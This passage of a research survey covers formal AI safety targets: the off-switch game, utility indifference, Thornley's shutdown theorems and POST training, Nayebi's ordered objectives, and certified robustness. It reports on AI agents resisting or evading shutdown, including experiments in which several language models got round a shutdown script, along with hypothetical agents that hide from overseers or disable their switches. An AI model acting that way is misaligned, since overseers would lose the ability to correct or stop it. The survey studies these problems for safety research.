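Kosoy regards the distance between theory and useful algorithms as the most serious criticism of her agenda. Its models had been either very simple or impossible to compute. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) tries to narrow the gap for one task, predicting the next symbol of a sequence without randomness. She requires the predictor to run quickly, have a strong proved limit on its mistakes, and become almost perfect on a rich class of sequences. Solomonoff induction fails the first requirement because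 it is uncomputable. Deep learning predicts text extremely well, but nobody has strong proved limits on its mistakes. Some fast statistical methods do have proofs, but among sequences without randomness they often master only those that repeat a fixed block.

Her measure of a sequence's complexity is the size m of the smallest *straight-line program* that produces it. Each rule in such a program builds a longer string by joining shorter ones. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, can be built from A = 0 and B = 1 by replacing A with AB and B with BA at each step. A becomes 01, then 0110, then 01101001. After 20 steps, A has more than a million symbols, although the program has only about 40 rules.

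A predictor can limit its mistakes on a sequence that a small program generates. It could list every sequence that a program of size m can produce, cross out those that disagree with what it has seen, and predict the symbol that comes next in most of the rest. If there are two symbols, each mistake removes at least half the remaining list, so a list of 2^800 sequences allows at most 800 mistakes. But no computer could store that list. Kosoy's predictor gets a bound of the same kind by using LZ77, a compression method that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Over n symbols it makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes, and its memory use has a bound of the same form. For the million Thue–Morse symbols, m log n is about 800. Random guessing would make about 500,000 mistakes on them.

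The bound is useful only for highly repetitive sequences. For n coin tosses, the smallest program is roughly n/log n in size, so the bound is about n, which every predictor satisfies. Kosoy had not tried the algorithm on real text when she announced it. She expected any decent text predictor would have to handle random processes, and called the present setting a toy model. The setting also involves no actions, so it doesn't yet connect with infra-Bayesian agents. She hopes to extend it to random processes and to these agents.

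Her next two papers show how a target can change during the search for an algorithm. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) introduces a more flexible measure, which also counts a sequence as simple if its repetitions are spread out at regular intervals. She found a predictor that runs in polynomial time and has a good bound on mistakes, but no meaningful bound on memory. So *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) narrows the class of sequences and recovers the memory bound, along with a running time nearly proportional to the length of the sequence when the sequence is structured enough. She doesn't know whether this tradeoff is unavoidable. Her three requirements came before any algorithm, but their precise form depended on what she could find algorithms for, much as Byrnes would expect.

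### Would a human-level learner have a guarantee?

Byrnes doubts that any learner with strong guarantees will have human-level ability. To predict how well an idea for an essay will turn out before its author has written it down, an AI needs to have already had the same idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes thinks that updating the weights on a list of hypotheses will never produce such ideas. People find new concepts partly because some thoughts are rewarding and others are unpleasant, so they learn which lines of thought to pursue. An AI that learned this way would have goals inside its learning process, and one of those goals might give it a reason to seize its off-switch. Such an AI might have no provable regret bound, or only one whose proof dealt with these dangers directly.

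Kosoy agreed that an AI has to learn how to think, and said she was already trying to formalise this. But she said her approach covers a class of desiderata, not just one class of algorithms. In her view, any reasonable algorithm for learning from rewards must have a regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks deep learning systems have this property too, but that researchers don't yet know the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. As a first lead, she cites a proof by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues that training a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar, sufficiently smooth network can express.

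The claim in this reply would be vacuous without the word "natural", because any fixed rule of behaviour has no regret for a prior that puts all its weight on an environment rewarding exactly that behaviour. As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, a satisfactory definition of "natural" is missing. The claim could still be true, and could guide research towards finding the prior that a successful network implicitly uses. But a safety proof requires a known prior and a bound that applies within the system's lifetime.

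### Theory without experiments

MIRI, where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, decided in 2024 to end its agent foundations work. The decision raises the question of how long such research can take and still be useful, which also troubles people in the field. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her agenda leads to a solution, but much less sure that the solution will arrive in time.

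In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) tries to explain why outsiders find the field hard to judge. He had worked in it for a little over three years, and he argues that it is neither mathematics nor science in the usual sense. Unlike a mathematician, whose theorems don't have to describe anything real, Altair wants to understand something real. Scientists look for theories that explain observations and test what those theories predict, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. He reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems. When people ask what experiments he plans, he finds it hard to imagine one that would help.

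He gives two reasons. The first is that the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and existing AI models don't display what he is trying to explain. The second is that, in his view, people already have enough experience of agents and lack only an understanding of it. His precedent is the theory of computation, much of which people worked out by thought alone once they had the right concept of a computer.

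The longest objection came from an anonymous commenter, who argued that researchers need experiments to find out whether their mathematics describes anything. Humans are fairly general, partly goal-directed agents, and current AI models are easy to test. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. The commenter also thought that computation might be a rare intuitive idea that has a neat formal definition, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest. Another reader, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that some of the most important concepts in science came from thought without experiments, including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity.

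The history of computing is a weaker precedent than Altair suggested. He wrote that Alan Turing developed his theory to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair said he wasn't very confident of his version. His other example, cosmology, shows that a science can succeed without experimenting on its subject, but cosmologists had many observations to explain.

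In the discussion, Altair narrowed his claim. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and he intends to test it once he has one. So far he has nothing definite enough to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years. This is more reasonable than refusing to test a finished theory, but outsiders can't tell whether he is making slow progress or none. His aim of making predictions about current systems is also hard to reconcile with his statement that existing models don't display the thing he studies.

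Cole Wyeth, another participant in the discussion, gave a more concrete answer. He had predicted from theory that language models would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution without special training, and he reported that they do. He called the connection very loose and was still working on a better example.

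## Can accepting human control be stated as a property and achieved?

Byrnes's test case for a provably safe AI was whether it would leave its own off-switch alone. If a machine maximises a fixed objective, and shutting down would leave that objective unfinished, then putting the switch out of people's reach raises its score. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a machine can have a reason to seize the switch without having a survival instinct.

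Russell and his colleagues tried to derive acceptance of human control from a broader property. A machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences, but is uncertain what they are, has a reason to let the person stop it. Other researchers make acceptance of control a separate requirement because they expect some machines to have the wrong objectives.

### From success to benefit

Bounded optimality leaves the utility function to the designer, but Russell's later target removes the fixed objective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind it: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

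An *assistance game* expresses these principles mathematically. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it and never sees the reward. The target is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

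Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make an agent act differently from one that is certain. If an agent is unsure which of several reward functions is right and will never learn more, it can average them and act as if the average were certain. In an assistance game the agent can learn more, because the human's actions, including reaching for the off-switch, carry information about θ.

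### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a small case in which a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can take the action at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and never makes a mistake.

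| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only if it is bad. In general, a robot facing a perfectly rational human provably never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If U is the action's value, waiting earns the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of U, the best the robot can expect without waiting. The same reasoning shows that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

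The result holds only if the human's choice is related to U. If the switch operates at random, letting the action through with probability q, waiting is worth 2q, and the robot does at least as well by acting.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

and deferring stops paying at e = 0.4. The number 0.4 is also the chance that the robot is wrong if it just acts. This isn't a coincidence. If the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10(p − e), acting is worth 10(2p − 1), and the robot should wait only if e is below both p and 1 − p. In this example, then, the robot defers as long as the human errs less often than the robot's own best guess would. A robot that is 99% sure of itself won't wait for a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

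Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right for a machine not to accept human control. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off-switch. In their model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The probability of misjudging an action is 1/(1 + e^(|U|/β)), where U is the action's value and β measures how irrational the person is. With β = 5, the person misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 12% of the time, and one worth 1 or −1 about 45% of the time.

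The robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. If its belief about U is a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 10, waiting for a perfect human to decide is worth about 3.1 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 1, the gain is about 0.008, so even a small loss from asking would make the robot go ahead. A designer could make the robot artificially unsure about U, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this makes it less valuable to its customers, and that its value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

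Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The 2025 paper recasts the problem as a signalling game, a standard model in which one player's move conveys information to another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that the robot in their game can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the off switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

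### When the robot's list of preferences is wrong

Ryan Carey raised a more basic objection in 2017, that the robot's incentive to defer comes from its model of what people might want, and programmers can get that model wrong.

Suppose the action is actually worth −10, because it causes a harm that the programmers forgot to include. Every hypothesis the robot considers gives the action a positive value, and the average is 6. The robot also believes that the human errs 5% of the time, so when the human reaches for the switch, it can explain this only as a mistake. It calculates that waiting is worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, which is less than 6, so it acts. This is the realizability problem again, so more evidence won't correct the robot. Carey wanted systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, checked piece of code works, rather than that the whole model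 of human preferences is right.

Supporters of assistance games can reply that the robot should always assign some probability to harms it can't describe. Suppose the robot in the example assigns a 10% probability to the action being worth −10 for some unknown reason. Acting is then worth 4.4 and waiting about 5.1, so it waits. It does so only if that probability is above roughly 3%, and the probability has to stay above that level while the robot collects evidence. Nobody has shown how to ensure this for a realistic set of preferences, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the problem of wrong models to future work.

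Carey returned to the subject with Tom Everitt in *Human Control* (2023). In their model the agent acts, the human responds, perhaps with a shutdown instruction, and the agent then decides what to do. The human may follow any policy, however irrational. An agent "solves" the problem if the human's expected utility is not negative. The robot in an example like Carey's fails this test because its action is really worth −10. The standard does not require the best possible result, but it measures the outcome for the human instead of the robot's estimate of it.

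### Corrigibility as a target of its own

Nate Soares and three colleagues had already named the alternative target in 2015. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their requirements, a corrigible agent

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
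- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

Their main candidate for meeting these requirements was *utility indifference*, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The designer adds a correction to the utility the agent gets from shutting down, so that it always equals the utility of carrying on. If carrying on is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 0, the correction is 100. The agent then gains nothing by blocking the shutdown button.

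The agent gains nothing by protecting the button either. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's payoff by 1, the agent expects 99 with the repair and 100 without, so it leaves the button broken. If it builds a second machine to help with its work, it has no reason to give that machine a button. Indifference therefore fails the last two requirements. It is also fragile, because a slight side benefit of disabling the button, or of pressing it, is enough to decide what the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sum up the finding by saying that the agent is "at best" indifferent between disabling the button and switching itself off.

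### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower target. His agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem* he explains why he looks for preferences that would make an agent behave this way instead of removing its means of resisting shutdown. Agents are more useful if they understand the world and have tools such as web browsers and robot limbs, but they could use the same knowledge and tools to resist.

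In 2024 he proved that suitable preferences are hard to find. In the central situation, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose the probability of a press is then 50%, 10% or 90% respectively, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. The expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone, 9.4 if it makes a press less likely, and 4.6 if it makes one more likely. The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. It assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, that it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices, and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects with one, it reliably chooses to prevent the press. If it has the opposite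 preference, it reliably chooses to cause the press.

So the agent has to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Further theorems, one by Soares and his colleagues and one by Thornley, show how rarely that happens. Under the theorems' conditions, slightly improving the long run makes an indifferent agent prefer it, which gives the agent a motive to resist shutdown. Making the long run slightly worse gives the agent a motive to seek shutdown.

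Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts it shows that shutdown is hard in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. The theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that has found something disgusting would rather eat it than drop it, but may still drop it when its owner tells it to. A request also gives the agent evidence that carrying on may do harm, as in the off-switch game. And an agent that cares at all about people's wishes won't be indifferent to tampering with the button after someone has asked it to stop. I think he is right that the theorem needs a further premise about how little the agent cares. But Thornley's proposal is meant to protect against an agent that has the wrong goals, and designers can't assume that such an agent cares enough.

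Experiments show that current systems sometimes resist shutdown, but not why. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested if the prompt also explained how to comply, which suggests confusion about the instructions more than an attempt to stay on. These results all come from one task in which nothing was at stake. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any run of an agent through a task into a shutdown test, which should provide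 evidence from a wider range of tasks.

### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's theorems on indifference assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, which roughly means that any lack of preference disappears if one option gets slightly better. His way out is to drop this assumption. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, the sequence of states and actions up to the moment it shuts down. In Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the target property is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST:

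- the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
- it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose the one with chips when offered the two mints. This pattern is possible, though no assignment of numbers to the three flavours can represent it. A POST-agent is an extreme case, since no improvement to a long life, however large, makes the agent reliably choose that life over a short one.

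One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could make trades that leave it worse off. It could swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. Some philosophers conclude that it would have a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan that avoids the loss and stick to it. If training can produce this behaviour, it doesn't matter to an engineer whether it is rational in the philosophers' sense.

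POST deals with choices whose results are certain. In the real world an agent's action only changes the odds of an early or late shutdown, so Thornley adds further conditions and proves that together they imply a rule he calls *Neutrality+*. If two options X and Y could both lead to the same set of trajectory lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

Σ_l u(X | l) > Σ_l u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory turns out to have length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the rule.

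Suppose that an agent expects a utility of 4 if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, with even chances. Hiding from its overseers would lower both utilities by 1 and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. An ordinary maximiser compares an expected utility of 7 with 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 and hides. The Neutrality+ agent adds the utilities without weighting them by these chances, so it compares 4 + 10 = 14 with 3 + 9 = 12 and doesn't hide. It acts like someone who is certain that they can't affect when they will die, and so doesn't try.

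This doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Even an agent that cares only about making paperclips would let people switch it off if resisting means fewer paperclips for each possible run length. Thornley thinks this makes POST easier to instil than a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on complicated facts about people. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts, but avoiding it by doing good work doesn't. POST instead depends on the length of a run, which is easy to observe. He calls the proposal a third line of defence, in case full alignment and that aversion both fail.

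A Neutrality+ agent will still take an action that delays shutdown if the action also gets it more at every possible trajectory length. When someone asked whether a POST-agent might build other agents to carry on its work, the reply was that POST alone prevents this only if the agent would have to give up too much to do it. An exact copy would also be neutral, though, and the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep its plans secret, so people would probably notice them.

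### A reward derived from the property

Ordinary training rewards one best action in each state, so it produces agents that choose predictably. To train for POST, Thornley and his colleagues derived a new reward scheme from the property, the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same small task many times without remembering earlier attempts. In attempt i, collecting a coin of value c earns

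λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most an agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short trajectory earn as much as a perfect long one. The first factor reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen more than their share of the time.

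With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen "long" ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the normal reward for an eleventh long run, and 1.69 times the normal reward for a short one. Over two runs with perfect play, an agent that always chooses "long" earns 1 + 0.949 = 1.949, and one that chooses by tossing a coin earns 2.001 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could earn 2.054 by alternating between the lengths, without choosing at random, so the designers hide those runs from it.

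In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) also derived two scores from POST. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, −Σ p log₂ p. With two lengths, it is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 1 for one that chooses each with equal probability. *Usefulness* is the fraction of coins the agent collects out of those available in a trajectory of the length it chose. They proved that over two or more attempts, every policy that maximises the expected DReST reward has the highest possible score on both. In their first experiments, a simple learner became useful and neutral, but they trained it on only one small maze.

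### Do trained agents have the property?

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and mazes that the agents hadn't seen before. Each maze was a grid of at most 5 × 5 squares with coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. The team trained agents on 976 mazes with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. Rotations and reflections of a test maze never appeared in training. The comparison agents earned a reward equal to the value of each coin. These are averages over five training runs:

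| | Usefulness on new mazes | Neutrality on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that split 79 to 21 between the two lengths in every maze would have a neutrality of about 0.75, so the trained agents were far from predictable but did not split evenly. The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents had done better on the training mazes, and they suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those mazes.

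They also used DReST to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such choices. On 1,000 new descriptions, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times, and never picked a worse one. When offered the chance to gain time by influencing a human overseer, a model trained with the ordinary reward did so in 91% of 100 cases, and the DReST model in 47%. This large drop doesn't tell us much about shutdown, because a model that had merely learned to choose at random between any two options would also score about 50%.

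A revised version of the work, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, has a better test. The team fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts about choices with guaranteed results, then tested them on 500 prompts in which the model could pay to lower the chance of an early shutdown. Paying always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length of time before shutdown, so an ordinary maximiser would pay and a Neutrality+ agent would not.

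| | Neutrality before and after | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 → 0.999 | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, since both models ended well below 50%. The models had learned POST almost perfectly, and some of what they learned carried over to a kind of choice they hadn't trained on. But they still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%, whereas a Neutrality+ agent never pays. The models also differed on control prompts. Qwen was willing to influence shutdown when doing so raised its score for each length, as the theory predicts. Llama often refused even then, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule, such as leaving shutdown alone. All the prompts are short written puzzles, and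 nobody has tested whether the training affects what a model does when it could really avoid shutdown.

An agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting much less than it could have. Suppose a short run can reach a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4. An agent that always chooses the long run collects 4, and a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the far coin is worth 100, they collect 100 and 51. Both agents still score perfectly, because the score compares an agent only with others whose runs were equally long. Thorstad objects that the loss has no upper limit, and that a longer life is often better because the agent can do more good in it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent that did well on the everyday measure would violate POST.

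Thornley answers that real agents will seldom face the choice in this form. Outside a maze, almost every option leaves some chance of the agent running for any given length of time before shutdown, so Neutrality+ applies and the agent doesn't choose at random. It works as well as it can for however long it has. It still won't give anything up to stay on longer, even when its user would want it to, and the team has yet to test how much useful work this prevents.

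### An ordered list of objectives

Aran Nayebi took up the broader target of Soares and his colleagues in a paper for the AAAI conference in 2026, partly because he had also proved lower bounds on how much communication it takes to align an AI with many human values. Corrigibility needs only a few. He proves that an agent maximising a single unconstrained reward can't be guaranteed to be corrigible, since a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the loss of the off-switch. His agent therefore has five separate objectives, each with a limited range:

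1. defer to the human, by waiting for approval before acting;
2. keep the off-switch working and within reach;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid closing off future options, compared with doing nothing;
5. do the task.

The order is strict, so no gain on a lower objective makes up for a loss on a higher one. Weights can enforce this. If every failure to defer lowers the score on the first objective by at least 0.1, and the other four objectives together can add at most 1, then any weight above 10 on the first objective puts deference ahead of everything else.

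Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. The result holds whatever mistakes the human makes. He extends the result to many steps and to agents that the first agent creates. The design also meets Carey and Everitt's standard of not leaving the human worse off in expectation.

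The proof assumes that the agent has these five objectives, in this order and with large enough gaps between them, and that it plans well enough to find the best policy or something near it. Nayebi allows for errors in learning and planning, and shows that the chance of failure grows only in proportion to them. He also proves that the probability of losing control over time stays strictly below 1, but this alone is a modest assurance because it allows a probability as high as 0.9. Nobody has measured the errors for a large language model trained this way, and he regards the resources needed to do so as an open empirical question.

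Strict orderings are a problem for an agent that looks far ahead, because almost any action slightly changes the chance that the off-switch will still work in ten years. An agent that ranked this chance above its task would spend all its effort on the switch and never do the task. Nayebi avoids the problem by making the four safety objectives tests of the next step only. For example, checking whether the agent has waited for approval doesn't require a forecast. But someone still has to train a capable system that applies these tests one step at a time while planning its task many steps ahead.

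The objectives also have to cover the right things. One reader asked whether the list needs a sixth objective, against killing everyone. Nayebi answered that the fourth objective already covers this, because killing everyone would close off a great many options. That is plausible if the measure of lost options is a good one, but the proof takes that measure as given.

### What each property demands and gives up

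| Target | What designers must get right | When the agent accepts shutdown | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit in an assistance game | A model that includes the human's real preferences and error rate | While the human's judgement is worth more than the agent's own | Obedience from a confident agent |
| Utility indifference | A correction that exactly balances the two outcomes | When blocking the button brings no side benefit | Any motive to repair or pass on the button |
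| POST with Neutrality+ | Training that carries over from simple choices to real ones | When resisting would cost it something whatever the length | The benefits of staying on longer |
| Nayebi's ordered objectives | Four safety measures and their order | Whenever the human decides | Task performance, even when the human is wrong |

The off-switch game shows how much these targets differ. If the human errs half the time, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. The assistance robot acts because it estimates that this is better for the human, while Nayebi's agent waits and accepts the loss. The robot's disobedience is a benefit if its estimate is right, but if the estimate comes from a faulty model, as in Carey's objection, only Nayebi's agent is still under control. A POST-agent doesn't consider the human's interests unless its own goals happen to include them.

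The two proposals also cover different kinds of control. Thornley's property covers shutdown, and he deliberately leaves out the rest of corrigibility, such as whether a system accepts changes to its goals or repairs a broken shutdown button. That may be enough for a company that can switch a system off, retrain it and start again. Nayebi's list covers more of what Soares and his colleagues asked for, but no experiments support his theorem yet, whereas Thornley's property already has a training method and a test that a model can fail.

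## What have robustness and privacy targets done to machine learning?

Only a few people work on corrigibility, so it is too early to see how its definitions will shape research. Large communities have worked on robustness and privacy for more than a decade. A robust classifier gives the same answer after small changes to its input. A private published result barely depends on any one record in the data used to produce it. Both targets led to theorems, training methods and new ways of measuring progress, but people use the privacy guarantee on real data far more than the robustness guarantee.

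### A label that small changes can't alter

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Other researchers proposed defences and tested them against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke the defences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 that had turned out weaker than reported. A defence that survives one attack may still fail against another, so some researchers began to look for proofs.

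Their target property says that a classifier f is robust at input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an ℓ2 change of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white or shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The usual score is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has proved the property at radius ε.

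### Bounding a network layer by layer

There are far too many possible changes to test each one, so *bound propagation* computes, one layer at a time, the range of values each part of the network could take.

For example, a network could have a single input x and output "cat" if its score is positive. Its two hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and its score is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The original input is 0 and ε is 1, so x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

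The simplest method computes a separate interval for each unit. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Because the lower end is negative, this doesn't prove that the score stays positive. The score never actually drops below 0.5, since h₁ and h₂ can't both be large, but the method ignores this relationship because it bounds each unit separately.

*Linear* bound propagation keeps track of how each unit depends on x by bounding the unit with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 0.5, and the answer is always "cat".

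In larger networks, the linear bounds may still be too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In the example, one hidden unit is zero in each case, so even plain intervals give the right bound of 0.5. But every further split can double the number of cases, and a hard problem may need a great many.

The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds, which it tightens by adjusting the lines, with this splitting. It came first in the 2026 competition for such tools, whose results Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. In the main track α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers, and Agate, an unfinished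 newcomer, gave 955. A verifier is a program and can have bugs, so the organisers include problems with known answers and hope eventually to make the tools output proofs that another program can check. (Rounding errors in computer arithmetic cause further trouble for these proofs.)

One set of competition problems comes from six recent networks built for high certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet is a harder set with more classes. The results for four of the networks, under the ℓ∞ norm, were:

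| Images and ε | Correct on unmodified images | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust. If the networks proved robust on every undecided case, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. Certified accuracy depends on how many cases the verifier can decide as well as on the network, which gives researchers a reason to train networks that are easy to verify.

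### Networks built around the proof

Another way to prove robustness is to limit how fast a network's score can change. If the score changes at most K times as fast as the input, a score of s can't reach zero within a distance of s/K. K is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on it. This bound is often too large to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

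Researchers therefore use layers that preserve distances, as a rotation does, so that the product stays at 1, and this requirement determines the network's design. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, prove that a convolution on one channel of an image, a standard operation that combines neighbouring pixels, preserves distances only if it does nothing but shift the image, with or without flipping its sign. The theorem assumes that the image wraps around at its edges. They therefore replaced convolutions with shifts, and they also found a way to keep the other layers distance-preserving during training that takes little computation. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks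 by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

### Randomised smoothing

A third method doesn't look inside the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a new one with a guarantee:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
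3. Answer with the most common label.
4. Use the counts to find a lower bound p_A on the probability of that label and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up.

The new classifier's answer then stays the same for every change of ℓ2 size less than

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

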